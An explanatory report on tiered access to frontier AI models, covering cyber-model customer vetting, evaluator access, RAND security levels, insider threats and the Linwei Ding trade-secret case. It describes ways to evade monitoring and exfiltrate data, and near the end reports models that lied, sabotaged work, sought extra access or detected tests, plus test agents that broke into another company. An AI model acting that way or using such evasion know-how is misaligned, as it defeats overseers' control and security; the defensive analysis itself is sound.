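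OpenAI has tried another kind of control with GPT-6 Cyber. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* reports that the company trained this version of Astra to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, after agents in its own test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The training should help when the model overreaches, but it helps less when a dishonest user claims permission he doesn't have. To guard against dishonest users, OpenAI relies on stricter identity checks and closer monitoring, which it introduced at the same time, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

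### Access for outside evaluators

AI companies also let outside organisations test their models for dangers, and these testers may need more access than customers do. Some only send requests and read the answers. Others inspect a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alter them to see what the model can do without its safeguards.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a guide to these risks in May 2026. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. Part of it looks like this:

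| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen or leaked credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| The computers that run it | Medium | Low | High | High |

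A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. Sending requests is among the least dangerous kinds of access overall, but it gets a "medium" for theft because someone can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic's report on the 24,000 accounts fits that rating.

The two right-hand columns cover trusted status that someone else uses or that nobody revokes. Hurel and colleagues say these problems make every other risk worse, whatever the evaluator is testing. They recommend logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity and a checklist for when an evaluator's work ends. Most of these are ordinary computer security measures, but the Mythos Preview incident, which came to light a few weeks before the guide appeared, suggests that they still need attention.

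The ratings come from research, public incidents and three workshops, and 39 experts contributed to the project as a whole. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision, and some of the threats rated are hypothetical. Google, which develops AI models, supported the work. The matrix is a sensible checklist for deciding what to protect, but a company can't use it to predict how often any of these threats will occur.

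### How often does the vetting fail?

Neither Anthropic's page on its verification programme nor OpenAI's help page on Trusted Access gives the share of applicants the company wrongly approves, or the share of verified users who go on to misuse their access. Anthropic says it aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Without an error rate, outsiders can't tell whether two days is long enough.

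The rate matters because a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. If each application had an independent 5 percent chance of fooling the reviewers, someone who applied every week for a year would have a 93 percent chance of getting in. The real chance should be far lower, because Anthropic asks for a government photo ID or a business registration number and can compare a new application with the old one. An attacker with a supply of different identities would be harder to recognise, as was the group with varied members in "Carnival Booth".

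Approval can also outlast the reasons for it. ENTER.CO reports that existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the highest tier, without a new approval for current models. Anthropic presumably vetted them carefully the first time, and it can withdraw access if it sees a violation of its policies. But an organisation's staff and contractors change, and a company that vets only once would miss those changes, as the FBI did with Hanssen.

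Anthropic and OpenAI could measure wrongful approvals with covert tests like those at airport checkpoints. For example, they could hire testers to submit 100 applications with invented employers and borrowed credentials. If reviewers approved three, the true approval rate for fake applications of that quality would probably be between 1 and 9 percent. Misuse by verified users is harder to count, since a company knows only about the cases it catches. It could at least publish how many accounts it has suspended in each tier and how long the misuse had lasted.

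### Who should get the tools first?

The main argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have equally good tools. In early June 2026, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. When it released Fable 5 days later, it dealt with this by blocking broadly, and accepted that this would also block some legitimate security work. Without tiers, the company would have had to give the full model to everyone or to no one.

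Defenders have used these models to find many software flaws. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Some partners later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. These are the partners' own counts, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published how severe the 129,000 flaws were or how many have been fixed.

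OpenAI can point to smaller results that outsiders helped to confirm. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report by two European Union cyber bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, which used several companies' models to review 27 software projects for flaws. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 percent of those as genuine.

Finding a flaw doesn't remove the danger until someone repairs it. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easier than ever, which left people with more reports to verify and more repairs to make. Early access does little for defenders who lack the staff for that work.

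The main objection is that a few companies now decide whose software gets protected first. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they describe as too dangerous to sell freely. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar complaint in April, calling Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

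OpenAI has said it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers clear criteria such as proof of identity, applied automatically where possible. But its reviewers also consider an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that requires judgement and probably favours well-known firms. Anthropic has moved some way towards OpenAI's position by opening Defense Access to individuals. But it still reserves its offensive tiers for organisations and reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government.

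Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use *open-weight* models with the safeguards removed. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer can't log requests, link accounts or withdraw access. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

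The benefit of selective access therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how many defenders can use it. Suppose defenders with access repair half of the remaining serious flaws in their software every three months. If all defenders had access, they would repair 75 percent of the flaws before attackers caught up with a six-month lead, but only 37 percent with a two-month lead. If the people who maintain half of all the vulnerable software never got access, even a six-month lead would result in about the same share of repairs as the two-month lead. Widening the programme could help as much as adding four months to the lead, although each new member also makes a leak more likely.

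Fraudulent accounts could shorten the lead. If a competitor can use them to collect millions of Claude's answers, train its own model on those answers and release the weights, that model could give attackers abilities that Anthropic meant to control. This would happen only if the copying transferred cyber skills in particular, and Anthropic's figures on accounts and exchanges don't show that it does. Anthropic's public models now block most cyber work, which should also make those skills harder to copy.

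## How does this apply to staff privileges at AI companies?

Customers reach an AI company's models through filters, usage limits and identity checks, but some of its staff have access without these controls. Staff access tiers protect model weights, training code and methods, unreleased models, and the safeguards that stop models from answering dangerous questions.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. But the file is often a terabyte or more, so copying it takes time and can show up on a network.

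Training methods are much harder to contain, because an engineer can simply remember a good idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns a few such methods can therefore reach the same performance with much less hardware.

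An employee can also do harm without taking anything. If she can switch off the safeguards for one account, she can give an outsider the access that customer vetting is supposed to prevent.

### Why staff are hard to sort into tiers

Few people have the most sensitive access. Suppose 40 people can work directly with the weights. Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs a baseline of normal behaviour, and 40 people with different jobs give it little to compare. If the company picks 5 percent of them for a closer look each week, it picks two people, and the other 38 will probably hear about it the same day.

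Researchers also need to know one another's permissions when they plan their work, because an experiment that needs full access has to be run by someone who has it. The tiers are therefore common knowledge inside the company, and an outsider can guess at them from job titles.

Some staff also build the monitoring. The engineer who writes the alert rules knows how much data someone can move before an alert goes off, and the engineer who repairs the logging system knows when it is down. Airport workers who know a scanner is broken have the same advantage, but they usually can't rewrite its software.

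RAND has two partial answers to this. A company can give outside testers an employee's login and ask them to try to steal the weights. It can also plant fake copies of the weights that set off an alert when anyone opens them, and tell very few employees where they are. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought such traps don't work.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights. Companies had begun publishing policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. RAND intended the levels to help fill that gap.

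| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How it deals with insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training, and no more access than a job requires |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Leaves deliberate insiders out of its threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all staff, caps on access, two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
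| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Occasional integrity tests of staff, and a waiting period before changes to the code that guards the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the secure area, and an isolated network |

A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still have little protection against its own employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 covers insiders, but it is designed for people such as a disgruntled employee. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service has a state's resources, so stopping him would presumably take SL4 or SL5. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

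At SL3, people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months, while other employees get an ordinary background check. Anthropic's verified customers likewise get more scrutiny along with more access.

The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but differed widely on how feasible it was to bribe, coerce or plant an employee. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and warns against using them as a formal standard.

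The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adds five matching levels for training methods. Programmes to detect insider threats start at the third level. The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing information so that few people know the whole of anything important, and it gets stricter from the second level upwards. A company might choose level four for its weights and only level two for its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

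Experts in the 2026 study also rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including the least capable. Many leaks would happen without a recruit, because staff can accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk or over dinner.

### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the company's chips, networks and software. According to the Justice Department's description of the first indictment, he began secretly copying them to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. A later indictment alleged that he copied more than 1,000 files in about a year, or roughly three a day.

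Google had software to stop confidential data from leaving and logged employees' file transfers. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the government's allegation that the engineer, Ding, evaded the software by copying text into a note-taking application on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs. Nobody at Google seems to have acted on the logs during the year of uploads.

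While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

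Google became suspicious only when it heard that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. According to the indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, security staff then checked camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this. Prosecutors later described the employee as a former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

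Door records can show only where a badge was. If an airport used them to look for workers who avoid checks, one colleague willing to use a worker's badge could fool it, unless someone compared the records with camera footage.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trade-secret convictions stood, but on 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time of the uploads to benefit the Chinese government, according to the ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

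On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

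Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The case is therefore better evidence of how much an insider can take than of what a competitor gained. It also suggests that punishment may be a weak deterrent. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge went above it because he thought it too low for such a serious theft. Someone who hopes to found a valuable company might accept that risk.

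### Nationality as a tier

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models, and it could impose the same controls on another model or company.

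The letter is based on a US export rule that defence contractors and chip makers have worked with for decades. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule is harder for AI companies to apply because a model can produce controlled information on request, so a list of restricted files doesn't cover everything an employee might see.

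Nationality has some advantages as a basis for a tier. An employer can check it with little effort, and an employee can't easily fake it. A foreign government may also have power over relatives who still live in the country, and RAND lists threats against family members among the ways to coerce an employee. These advantages don't show how much a rule based on nationality achieves once an adversary knows about it.

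Suppose a foreign intelligence service can approach ten employees before somebody reports it. Suppose also that each foreign employee has a 2 percent chance of agreeing to help, and each American a 1 percent chance. Without a nationality rule, the service approaches ten foreign employees and has an 18 percent chance of recruiting at least one. If the company bars foreigners from accessing the model weights, the service approaches ten Americans, and its chance falls to just under 10 percent.

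The rule helps in this example, even though it tells the service whom to approach. Suppose, however, that the company used to catch half of all recruits before they did any damage, which left a 9 percent chance of a successful theft. If it now stops checking the Americans because it considers them safe, the chance rises to almost 10 percent. As in the two-tier model, lighter checks on the trusted group can cancel the benefit of having one.

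The assumption that Americans are half as likely to agree may also make the rule look more effective than it is. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story to suit the target. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to campaign for openness at AI companies or for slower AI development.

A rule against foreign persons would probably not have applied to Ding. He is a Chinese national, but he became a US permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload, and US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens.

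The rule would also exclude a lot of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would affect a smaller share. But some of the others would presumably leave, and China is actively recruiting.

#### Vetting by contacts and access

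Just Security proposes vetting staff according to what they can access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a check against government lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons-related questions would be asked about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest review, followed by continuous vetting.

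This is a better basis for a tier, because a recruiter can look up a person's nationality more easily than the results of a confidential review. But it doesn't hide who has access, and it can't avoid nationality completely. US rules for military technology include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

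State law can also restrict screening. In California, where most leading AI companies are based, an employer that uses an outside firm for certain background reports must tell the applicant and let her ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an applicant shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. An honest employee whom the government misjudged would then struggle to learn why she had lost her access.

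### Controls that bind everyone

A company can also limit what any employee can do, however much it trusts her. If even the chief scientist can't copy the weights alone, bribing or coercing her is less useful. RAND's security levels combine several such limits.

#### Fewer copies and two approvals

At SL3, the weights stay in a few central locations, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. These limits matter because a thief needs only one badly protected copy.

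RAND also recommends that two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no emergency override that one person could use. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious change. These rules also bind the people who build the monitoring, which a background check can't do. But they suit rare actions. A company couldn't operate if a second person had to approve every document an engineer opened, and Ding's job involved reading documents.

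RAND still uses tiers here, suggesting that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 should be able to make copies. A recruiter would want to know who the 20 are, but the approval rule makes each of them less useful to him, and a list of their names would go out of date because RAND requires staff to renew their permissions regularly.

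#### Limits on how much data can leave

RAND gives the example of letting each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the computers that hold the weights. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte file. But a thief could use less than the whole file, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of it. One person could take that much in about eight years, and ten people working together could do it in ten months.

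RAND also suggests capping everyone's combined output at, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte file, that is 10 gigabytes, which one researcher using a full quota would reach in ten months. Fifty researchers could use their full quotas without exceeding the cap only if the file were at least about 60 terabytes. A company would therefore have to adjust RAND's figures to its own models.

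Output limits do little to protect documents. At 100 kilobytes a page, the roughly 2,000 pages that Ding took would come to about 200 megabytes, a fifth of one researcher's monthly quota.

#### Logs that staff cannot edit

From SL2 onwards, RAND asks for records that nobody can alter. At SL4 the hardware must prevent changes, so that even the logging system's administrator can't remove her own traces. The records are useful only if somebody reads them, as Hanssen's searches at the FBI showed.

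Random sampling could make reviewing uploads manageable. If reviewers had checked a random one in every 200 files that Google's staff uploaded to outside or personal accounts, they would have had an over 99 percent chance of picking at least one of Ding's 1,000 files. If they recognised a disguised file as confidential only one time in ten, the chance of catching him would still have been about 39 percent. Both figures assume that the logs captured all his uploads.

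A random review of this kind also has no turn-back point, because an employee can't tell which of last week's transfers a reviewer will open. But by the time of the review, the files have already left. Ding kept his in a cloud account for months before he downloaded them, so an early discovery might have given Google time to act, but someone selling files to a competitor could hand them over on the first day.

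#### AI agents as insiders

Checks on debts or foreign contacts are irrelevant to an AI model, but a cap on outgoing data works on it much as it does on a person. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat models with staff-like access to sensitive systems as potential insiders, and test, monitor and restrict them accordingly. In experiments, some models have lied, sabotaged work or tried to gain extra access, though the paper cautions that this doesn't show they would do so in ordinary use. Models can sometimes detect a test, so a good result may also be misleading.

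### What the controls cost

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would slow down research. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Some also considered output limits extremely useful and almost painless, but others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

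Waiting for approval can waste a lot of staff time. If 200 researchers each need permission twice a week, and each request leaves them idle for two hours, the company loses 800 hours a week, the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs. It can avoid much of this by building tools that let researchers run or adjust a model without being able to copy it, and by requiring approval only for work the tools don't cover.

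Some of that work is safety research. RAND notes that popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work internally, needs full access to the weights and so breaks the SL3 rules. A company that applied those rules without providing new tools would hinder some of its safety researchers.

Protecting ideas disrupts work more than protecting a file does. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to restrict researchers' travel and communication, vet staff to government standards and move work into isolated facilities. Researchers who can't discuss a problem with another team may repeat that team's work or miss a mistake that a colleague would have spotted. Some of these measures might need the government's help.

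Security also requires staff. RAND suggests that at SL3 the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a company with 5,000 employees would need at least 250.

The effect on morale is harder to measure. The June directive singled out foreign employees by cutting them off from models that some of them had presumably helped to build. Rules that apply to everyone avoid this, but heavy monitoring can make all employees feel like suspects, and a company depends on their goodwill to hear about problems. A Defense Department report cited by RAND found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues are more likely to speak up if they expect the company to offer help first.
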